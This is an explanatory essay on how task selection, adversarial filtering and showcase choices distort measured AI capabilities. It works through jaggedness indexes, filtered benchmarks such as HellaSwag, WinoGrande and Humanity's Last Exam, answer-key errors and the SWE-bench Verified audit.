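# How failure hunting, adversarial filtering and showcase selection distort the reported capabilities of AI

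## Uneven AI capabilities and how the choice of tasks changes the measurement

The same AI system can beat trained specialists at one task and do worse than an ordinary adult at another, and the gap often has little to do with how hard people find the two tasks. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. Both results appear in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a trade-press account of Stanford University's yearly AI survey. Any measurement of how uneven AI is, or whether it is becoming less so, therefore depends on which tasks are chosen.

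A system's capability profile is its measured performance on each task or domain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out a job over many steps. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), a news account of that report, the agents, working on their own, completed 79% of assignments to monitor a model's training, 35% of assignments to launch a training run, and 25% of assignments to write code for inference systems, the software that runs a finished model.

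Jaggedness is the usual word for uneven AI capabilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), defines it as how far a system's profile of strengths and weaknesses departs from that of the human population. Unequal numbers alone don't make a model jagged under this definition, because people are uneven too, and a model whose peaks and valleys match the human ones counts as smooth. The paper traces the observation of jaggedness back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that machines could do high-level reasoning more easily than basic perception.

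Unevenness matters because people cite it both for and against the view that AI is becoming generally intelligent, and some arguments about catastrophic risk rest on that view. I. J. Good's 1965 argument, for instance, starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so builds even better ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, takes the strange errors described in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* as a sign that these systems do not model the world as people do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite its gaps. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, caution that neither an absurd mistake nor a brilliant score on one type of task settles whether a system is generally intelligent.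 A jagged profile would not settle whether a system is dangerous either. Morris and colleagues think it might keep a system dependent on human help, but a spike in AI research skills could be worrying by itself.

### Where the word "jagged" came from

The term goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment run with Boston Consulting Group, which gave 758 of its consultants realistic assignments. About a third of them, chosen at random, worked without AI. Others had GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time, and the rest had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts for it.

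About half of the consultants (385) developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 sub-tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. With GPT-4, they completed 12.2% more of the sub-tasks, worked about 25% faster and earned better marks from human graders. The working paper reported a quality gain of more than 40%; the version that *Organization Science* published in March 2026 reported about 32%, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

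The other 373 consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in a set of interview notes changed the conclusion. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompting. This unevenness is why AI's capabilities are described as a jagged frontier. AI can handle some tasks but not others that look about equally difficult, and a worker has no obvious way of telling which is which.

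The researchers chose both tasks deliberately rather than sampling them at random from consultants' usual work. They picked the shoe project because GPT-4 could handle it, and they went through several iterations of the brand case to find one that GPT-4 would get wrong. The experiment therefore shows that both kinds of task exist, and that able people with money at stake will make errors by relying on a model. It doesn't measure what share of consulting work is of each kind, and the drop of 19 percentage points comes from one case designed to produce a drop. Even in that case, the result depends heavily on the scoring. Graders rated the GPT-4 users' written recommendations 18% to 25% higher than the control group's, whether or not the writer had picked the right brand.

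Other writers have since used "jagged" in different senses. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to contrast AI with human abilities, which he described as highly correlated and as improving together from birth to adulthood. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for a model that answers one prompt correctly and then gets a similar-looking prompt wrong with equal confidence. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists further senses from the literature, including larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain tests, accuracy declining when a model spends more computation on reasoning, and performance collapsing as problems grow more complex. A claim that AI is getting "less jagged" may be true in one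 of these senses but false in another.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put a number on unevenness across tasks. For each task, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human mean *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The result is how many human standard deviations the model scores above or below the average person, which makes a mathematics score comparable with a score on visual puzzles. Morris and colleagues then clip the result at a limit *C*. They suggest a limit of 3, so anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. Without the clip, one task at which computers are vastly superhuman would outweigh all the others. They acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and mention tying it to a human percentile (the 99th is about 2.3, the 99.9th about 3.1) or using medians instead.

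The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped values z′ over the *N* tasks in the profile, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ − z̄′)² ]

The index runs from 0 to *C*. It measures the spread of a model's performance across tasks, not its overall level, so a model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything gets 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse.

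The worked example uses two tests and two Google models. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that its makers intended to be easy for people and hard for machines.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
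| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two values average 0.49, each lies 1.50 from that average, and the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average rises to 1.38 and the index falls to 0.91. The newer model is better at both tests and smoother, because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.3 on the mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method. They do not endorse the two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), and they leave estimating the jaggedness of actual models to later research.

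### How the tasks move the index

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the model's scores, so for a given model it depends entirely on which tasks are chosen. If a tester added eight more mathematics contests to the published results and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on each, the profile would have nine high values and one low one. The index would drop from 1.50 to 0.90, about where Gemini 3 Pro stood, so the extra mathematics tests would produce as much apparent smoothing as a whole model generation, without any change to the model. If the tester instead added a single task on which the model fell to the lower clip of −3, the index would rise to 2.05. A profile with half its tasks at each clip would give the maximum of 3.

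The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. The maximum is 15 on AIME and 100% on ARC-AGI-1, which caps the two values at 2.50 and 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore still have an index of 0.47, which would reflect the spread of human scores rather than any weakness in the model.

The index also depends on which people form the baseline. The example compares the model with experts in mathematics, the contest's own entrants, but with a general baseline on the puzzles. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME. Measured against them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would very probably hit the upper clip in mathematics, which would make its index 2.01.

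Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a proper way to weight cognitive tasks, so even testing all of them might not solve this problem. They imagine a full taxonomy of these tasks, a weight for each type, and a formula that combines the results into one score for general intelligence. Another taxonomy with other weights would be about as plausible and would give a very different score. They are arguing against ranking all minds on a single line, but the same difficulty applies to an index of spread, which also needs a list of tasks and, at least implicitly, a weight for each. It seems to me less damaging for narrower claims. How well a model does the work of paralegals, for example, depends on a definite set of tasks, even if listing them is laborious.

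A task population is the full set of tasks that a claim covers. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose one. A tester can start from human cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which fall into a manageable ten to twenty broad categories. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes this approach and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% is human-level general intelligence. It also warns that a system can use its strengths to compensate for profound weaknesses, and so look more general than it is. A tester can instead start from practical skills, which are easier for users to interpret but hard to list. One American government database has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills. The third way is to start from what people actually use AI for, which is closest to AI's economic effects but shifts whenever users change their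 habits.

Infobae reports that OpenAI estimates its own agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. The rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers had learned to delegate the tasks agents do well, but it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers had started delegating harder tasks.

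A selection rule determines which tasks from a population enter a test and which results reach the public. Some rules, such as random sampling, give a roughly accurate score. If a model can solve 900 of the 1,000 tasks in a population, a random sample of 100 will contain about 90 that it can solve. A rule that depends on how the model performed can badly distort the score. The same model would score 0% on 100 tasks drawn from its failures and 100% on 100 tasks drawn from its successes.

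Three such rules shape most of what the public hears about AI. Developers practise showcase selection by publishing a system's best results, or the tests on which it does well. Mitchell observes that launch announcements usually feature benchmarks on which the new system beats its competitors. In failure hunting, researchers and ordinary users look for tasks that a system gets wrong and report those. Benchmark builders often use adversarial filtering, removing the items that one or more existing models answer correctly and keeping the rest as the test.

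## How tests are filtered against existing models

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to deal with a weakness of multiple-choice tests. People who write wrong answers unintentionally leave clues in them. The wrong answers may be shorter than the right one, for example, or use certain words more often, and a model that learns the pattern can score well without understanding the question.

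SWAG is a multiple-choice test of predicting what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption, the opening words of the next, and four possible endings, only one of them right. A language model generated 1,023 wrong endings for each question. The researchers used nine of these at a time and kept the rest in reserve. In each round, they split the questions at random and trained a filter model on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones. The filter model combined simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and its common words. In the other 20% of questions, the researchers replaced wrong endings that the filter model had recognised easily with ones that it rated as more plausible. The filter model's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance over many rounds.

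Crowd workers then ranked the real ending against five generated ones, and the researchers threw out any generated ending that was gibberish or that a worker ranked best. The finished test had 113,000 questions. People got 88% of them right, and the best models of the time got less than 60%.

BERT, a Google language model released later in 2018, soon scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still got 74.8% when it was given only the endings, without the caption. It got 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled, where guessing would give 25%. The filter had removed the clues that its simple classifiers could use but left others that a stronger model could find.

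HellaSwag used BERT itself as the filter model and OpenAI's GPT to write the wrong endings, and it added passages from the how-to website WikiHow. The better text generator mattered as much as the better filter. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on filtered endings from SWAG's old language model, but it dropped below 30% on GPT's endings. People scored 95.6% on the final test of 70,000 questions, while BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, scored 47.3%.

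Filtering also introduced faulty questions. At first people got 60% on the questions from video captions, partly because some of the "wrong" endings were reasonable. Workers flagged these endings and the researchers replaced them over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%. BERT's accuracy on the video questions rose too, from 25.5% to about 52% in the final test. So some of the difficulty after filtering came from bad questions rather than the task itself.

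### Removing whole questions with AFLite

SWAG's method needs a large stock of spare wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that needs less computation and removes whole questions instead, so it works on many more kinds of dataset. The paper's dataset was meant to be a larger and harder successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge, because language models had already reached about 90% on a version of that challenge. The original has 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

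Crowd workers wrote 77,000 new questions in pairs of this kind. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 passed. The researchers used 6,000 of them to adapt RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to the task and then discarded those 6,000. RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. AFLite then worked through these steps:

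1. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier, a very simple kind of model, to predict the right answer from the embedding.
2. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the questions outside its training set.
3. Repeat both steps 64 times with new random draws.
4. Score each question by the share of predictions about it that were correct.
5. Remove the 500 highest-scoring questions, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
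6. Start again with the questions that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500, or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, each question would be outside the training set in about 50 of the 64 runs, and it would qualify for removal if the classifiers answered it correctly in at least 38 or so of those. After more than 60 rounds, 12,282 questions remained. In one removed pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A classifier can solve both versions by matching "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored". One question in a surviving pair asked whether Robert, who woke at nine, or Samuel, who woke at six, had less time to get ready for school. People scored 94% on the filtered test, and the best model scored 79.1%.

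Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, put the aim into a formula. From a dataset *D*, choose the subset *S*, with at least *n* questions, that minimises *R*(*S*):

minimise R(S) over all S ⊆ D with |S| ≥ n

Here *R*(*S*) is the expected accuracy of simple classifiers on questions they have not seen, using only the embeddings. There are too many subsets to try them all, but *R*(*S*) equals the average of the questions' predictability scores, so AFLite approximates the best subset by repeatedly removing the most predictable questions and recalculating the scores.

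There is good evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues planted a false clue in 75% of the points of an artificial dataset, and AFLite removed a large share of the points that carried it. They also applied it to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The filter cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 182,000, and accuracy on the filtered data fell from 92% to 62%. But a model trained on the remaining third did better than one trained on the full set when both took a separate test on which relying on shared words leads to wrong answers. It scored 46.3% against 28.2% on one part of that test, though it did slightly worse on some parts of two other tests.

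AFLite removes questions because they are predictable, but a question may be predictable simply because it is easy. Among the photographs AFLite kept from ImageNet, a collection for testing image recognition, the monarch butterflies include a cocoon and the chickadees sit in unusual poses. Le Bras and colleagues argue that this variety makes the test more accurate. That seems right for testing whether a model can recognise monarchs in every form. But for estimating how often a model will identify the butterflies in ordinary holiday photographs, the discarded pictures are more representative.

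Filtering can also undo part of a test's design. The Winograd challenge pairs its sentences so that the same word association can't give the right answer to both. AFLite often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the surviving questions have no partner. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the surviving questions don't meet the original challenge's criteria.

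### Writing questions until a model fails

In another method, people write questions while a model answers them, and keep trying until it gets one wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes three rounds of this for the same task as SNLI, judging whether one sentence implies another. After each round, the researchers set aside a new test set and trained a new model on data that included the latest examples. Writers in the next round had to find examples that the new model got wrong. Writers also explained their examples. The examples became harder and more complex with each round.

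The filter is applied to every draft question a writer tries. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that writers usually have an incentive to find questions the model fails, and that the resulting test sections generally contain only those questions. A writer who notices that the model mishandles numbers has a good reason to write more questions about numbers, so the method can over-represent a weakness as well as exclude the model's successes.

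*Dynabench* (2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform where researchers could collect data for various language tasks against the best available models, over as many rounds as they liked. Its builders hoped that the failures would reveal models' shortcomings and serve as training data for better models. Later projects tried to keep the questions from becoming artificial. According to *Dynatask* (2022), a Stanford team collecting examples of positive and negative sentiment gave its writers prompts to encourage natural and varied sentences.

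### Screening expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam applies the same idea to specialist knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI invited academics to submit questions with short, checkable answers that a web search wouldn't quickly turn up. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

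*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested each question before submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all leading models at the time. Questions without images were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that called for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

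| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | Over 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated the models and went to human review | About 13,000 |
| Questions in the public test | 2,500 |

The first figure counts attempts rather than separate questions. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change the question, for example by adding answer options, and the changed version might then pass the filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve the 13,000 questions that passed, and a second round of review chose the final set. The organisers also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had been tuned to the public ones.

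A question passed if the models failed it on a single attempt, so a question that a model gets right one time in ten had a 90% chance of getting past that model. This is one reason the models used for filtering later scored a little above zero on the finished test. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design, and that they chose not to filter more strictly. The screening can also favour questions with errors in the answer key, since a model that gives the true answer will be marked wrong.

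### Choosing tasks that people can solve and machines cannot

The ARC-AGI tests, a series that began with the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, are designed around tasks that people can solve and machines cannot. HellaSwag and WinoGrande took much the same approach, filtering their questions against models and also checking that people could answer them. Humanity's Last Exam also requires questions that models get wrong, but it doesn't require that people in general can answer them, and most couldn't.

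Keeping only the tasks that people can solve and a model cannot selects directly for a gap between people and machines. Suppose people and a model can each solve 800 of 1,000 tasks, with 640 in common, so both score 80% on the full set. People alone can solve 160 tasks, the model alone can solve another 160, and neither can solve the remaining 40. A test filtered by this rule will show people at 100% and the model at 0%, and it will leave out the 160 tasks that only the model can solve.

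A test built from tasks that people do better than machines can show that machines lack some ability that people have, but it can't show how common such tasks are. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below average on ARC-AGI-1 partly because the test's makers looked for puzzles of this kind.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measure the gap question by question. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that a test-taker answers correctly is

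p = σ(γ(β − θ))

where *β* is the test-taker's skill, *θ* is the question's difficulty and *γ* is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled test-takers. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A question's margin is the probability for a skilled person minus the probability for a skilled model. If the person would succeed 90% of the time and the model 40%, the margin is 0.5.

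This helps to remove bad questions. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has two defensible answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi, so skill makes little difference and *γ* is close to zero. Both probabilities are then about 0.5, and the margin is nearly zero. A filter that checked only whether a model had failed might keep the question.

### What filtering does to scores and rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported the fullest experiment on these effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 language models and four datasets: SNLI, a similar dataset called MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They changed AFLite to filter only the test questions, not the training data. They used each model in turn as the filter model, then tested all 18 on each filtered test.

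Stronger filter models generally made the tests harder for all the models tested. On the unfiltered MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest filter model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, the same models with the same training all scored 45% or lower, where guessing would give about 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA the drop was smaller, and most models stayed well above chance.

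The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between roughly 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, so a handful of answers could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues suggest that some of this reordering is to be expected when most of the remaining questions are too hard for every model. On the two common-sense tests, the stronger models still tended to score higher, though the order varied.

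A model did particularly badly when it and the filter came from the same pretrained model. Almost every model then dropped several places in the rankings, and none rose. This is compatible with BERT-Large coming first on HellaSwag even though it was the filter model. BERT-Large may have been far enough ahead of its rivals to take a larger penalty and still lead, and HellaSwag has no unfiltered version to show how large its lead would otherwise have been. Filtering against BERT also hurt other models. One that had scored 59% on SWAG got 33.3% on HellaSwag.

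Filtering also favoured questions on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets' creators had kept it if at least three agreed. Stronger filter models left items with lower agreement. Some of these may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, and the experiment can't separate the three. A score on the filtered test therefore depends heavily on the questions with the least certain answers.

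Phang and colleagues found similar signs in Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. In those later rounds, most models scored near chance, apart from the largest versions of DeBERTa. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance because the writers had collected the questions it got wrong.

The largest of the 18 models had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and all of them were trained on examples of the task before being tested. It would be valuable to repeat the study with models from 2025 or 2026, which are far larger and usually tested without such training. The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam offer only a rough check. Among the models used to filter its questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Grok 2, which was not used for filtering, scored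 3.0%, so the questions were also hard for at least one other model of that generation. The highest score was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the questions without images. It was not used for filtering either, which may explain its higher score, but it may also have simply been a better model. There is no way to tell without an unfiltered version of the exam.

### Whether a filtered test can measure ability

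Bowman, a co-author of the Phang paper, argues more generally that anyone can build a test on which a fallible model scores zero by collecting its mistakes. A model that answers 99.9% of a million questions correctly still gets 1,000 wrong, which is enough for a respectable benchmark. Sufficiently similar models should also do very badly on that benchmark, whatever their ability. The model scores zero because of how the test was built, so the score shows only that the model isn't perfect.

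Bowman extends the argument to people. Many disagreements between the people who label language data are matters of judgement rather than carelessness, and the answer key usually records the majority view. Even a perfectly careful and qualified person will sometimes side with the minority, and those answers will count as errors. A test built only from those questions would give that person a score of 0%. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of a model's capabilities. In his view, researchers who cite them without mentioning the selection are underclaiming, his word for scholarly claims that make AI systems look less capable than they are.

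AFLite filters with weak classifiers rather than with the full model, so the full model isn't guaranteed to score zero. Bowman notes that AFLite can still distort absolute scores by an arbitrary amount. He leaves open whether filtered tests can rank models fairly, a question Phang and colleagues took up.

Builders of filtered tests reasonably argue that ordinary tests stop being informative. Phan and colleagues point out that leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise describes Humanity's Last Exam as a response to this saturation. An unfiltered sample of questions may measure overall performance more accurately, but if nearly all the questions are easy for current models, measuring the difference between two good models takes a great many questions.

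Zellers and colleagues go further in *HellaSwag* and argue that tests should evolve along with models. When a model solves one version, researchers should use that model to filter the next. They should call the underlying task solved only when they can no longer build a harder version. This process is useful for finding remaining weaknesses, but it is a very demanding standard for solving a task, because Bowman's argument implies that the cycle can continue as long as models make any mistakes that people don't.

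A filtered test can measure progress even if its absolute scores are hard to interpret. The best model in 2019 scored 79.1% on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects later results, in which GPT-4 scored 87.5% and Meta's Llama 2 models ranged from 69.2% for the smallest to 80.2% for the largest. This is roughly the order one would expect, which suggests that a test filtered against a 2019 model can still distinguish between much later ones. Sung and colleagues, who tracked models from 2020 to 2024, found that adversarial datasets become less effective as models improve, some faster than others.

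However, rising scores don't show what has improved. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If that is right, the filter left enough shortcuts for a later model to exploit, as SWAG's filter had for BERT. Phan and colleagues caution that when scores are close to zero, small increases are weak evidence of progress, because chance alone can produce them.

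## What a score on a filtered test shows

An adversarial filter keeps every question on which the filter model's answer differs from the answer key. Usually the model's answer is wrong, but sometimes the key is wrong, and the filter then counts a correct answer as a failure and adds the faulty question to the test.

### How filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

Suppose a benchmark builder starts with 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key. The filter model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, so the filter removes 855 of them and leaves 95. If the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key, all 50 faulty questions survive too. The finished test has 145 questions, and 34% of them have a wrong key, up from 5% before filtering.

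If *e* is the share of wrong keys before filtering and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the share of wrong keys afterwards is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Filtering keeps every question with a wrong answer key, but it keeps a sound question only if the model got it wrong. This multiplies the odds that a question has a wrong key by 1/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy on sound questions. For a model that is 90% accurate, the odds increase tenfold.

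| Filter model's accuracy on sound questions | Questions left of 1,000 | Wrong keys among them | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 60 | 50 | 84% |

The problem gets worse as models improve. HellaSwag proposes filtering each new version of a test against the latest model. But if that model is 99% accurate and 5% of the answer key is wrong, most questions in the new version would be marked against a wrong answer, and a test-taker who knew every true answer would score 16%.

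The assumption that a model never matches a wrong key is a little too strict. A model can match one by luck on a multiple-choice question, or because it has the same misconception as the question writer. If it matched one wrong key in five, the share in the 90% example would be 30% instead of 34%. Using several filter models raises the share. When a question survives only if every model fails it, *a* becomes the chance that at least one model answers correctly, which is higher than any single model's accuracy.

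### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that several leading models had failed. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI tools. About 29% had answers that the published literature contradicted or showed to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

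An ordinary error rate among the submissions could have produced a figure of this size. If 5% of the roughly 70,000 submission attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed the model filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 that passed, or 27%. This is only a plausibility check, because one question could account for several attempts, and human reviewers later cut the 13,000 to 2,500, presumably removing some of the questions with wrong keys.

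Phan and colleagues replied to FutureHouse in an appendix to their paper, where they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough. They also announced HLE-Rolling, an edition they would keep updating. Part of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% probably comes from what each team counted, since an expert can disagree with a correct answer and an answer can be misleading without being false. FutureHouse's figure also covers less than a fifth of the exam, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics, where errors in the answer key may be rarer or at least easier to prove.

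*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most thorough correction so far. Outside specialists examined each question, its answer and its worked solution. The team also had several leading models attempt each question eight times and compared their answers with the key. Two separate groups of experts each proposed a correction for questions that looked faulty but repairable, and internal experts settled on the final wording.

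| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as first released | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

This doesn't mean that 73% of the exam has bad answers, because the team also counted missing assumptions, formatting mistakes and flaws in the worked solution as defects. The worked solution doesn't affect a model's score. Many questions were uncertain only because the team lacked the expert they needed.

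The change in scores is a better guide. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original wording or key was wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the questions the team compared. That share is closer to FutureHouse's 29% than to the 15.4% from Phan and colleagues, although it includes badly worded questions as well as wrong keys.

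The gain may be somewhat overstated. Comparing the answer key with the models' answers exposes a wrong key more easily when the models know the true answer than when they repeat the mistake, so the corrections are more likely to raise scores than to lower them. Adding a missing assumption can also make a question easier. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and has an interest in the results of such tests, though Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to human experts and published a record of the changes.

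### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code and must write a fix, which automatic tests then check. OpenAI commissioned the set in 2024 as a version of an older benchmark with the bad tasks removed, and three software engineers reviewed each candidate task.

OpenAI's engineers selected tasks by model failure when they audited SWE-bench Verified, though they had not filtered the tasks against a model when they built the set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

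In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a working fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the bug report didn't describe. One such task described a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other problems that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. A further 5.1% had other faults.

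The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, so it overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. That share would be 16% if the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI didn't audit, were all sound, and higher if any were flawed. In the 16% case, o3 consistently solved 362 of the 418 sound tasks, or 87%. Flawed tasks can therefore make up a moderate share of a benchmark but most of the remaining failures once a model solves most of the sound tasks.

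The flaws also limit how much progress the benchmark can show. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The slow rise could then mean that models were nearing that limit, rather than that their coding skills had stalled.

However, some models passed flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Its training data had evidently covered the project's later history. OpenAI then used another model to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for such knowledge, and all three reproduced original fixes or details of the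 task text for some tasks.

The formula's assumption that a model can't match a wrong key fails if the model has seen the key. On a flawed task, a model may even have to remember the key to pass. Flawed tasks therefore lower the scores of able models at first, and later raise the scores of models that have seen the solutions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting them. OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, since its own models are scored on the benchmark, but it published the examples in enough detail for others to check.

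### How a score can rise without improvement

Even if the answer key has no errors, an unchanged model can appear to improve on a filtered test, because on a retest it correctly answers some of the questions it failed by bad luck during filtering. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Let *p* be the model's probability of answering a given question correctly, and suppose that the questions are spread evenly over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. The model's average score is then 50%. A builder keeps a question only if the model fails it *k* times in a row. A question survives with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the average chance of success among the survivors is

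∫ p(1 − p)ᵏ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ dp

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The upper one equals 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) and the lower one equals 1/(k + 1). Dividing them gives an expected retest score of

1 / (k + 2)

After one failure, the same model scores 33% on the retest. After two it scores 25%, and after six 12.5%. Compared with the 0% the model scored during filtering, these figures look like a large improvement, even though the model hasn't changed. Requiring more failures reduces the rebound but never eliminates it.

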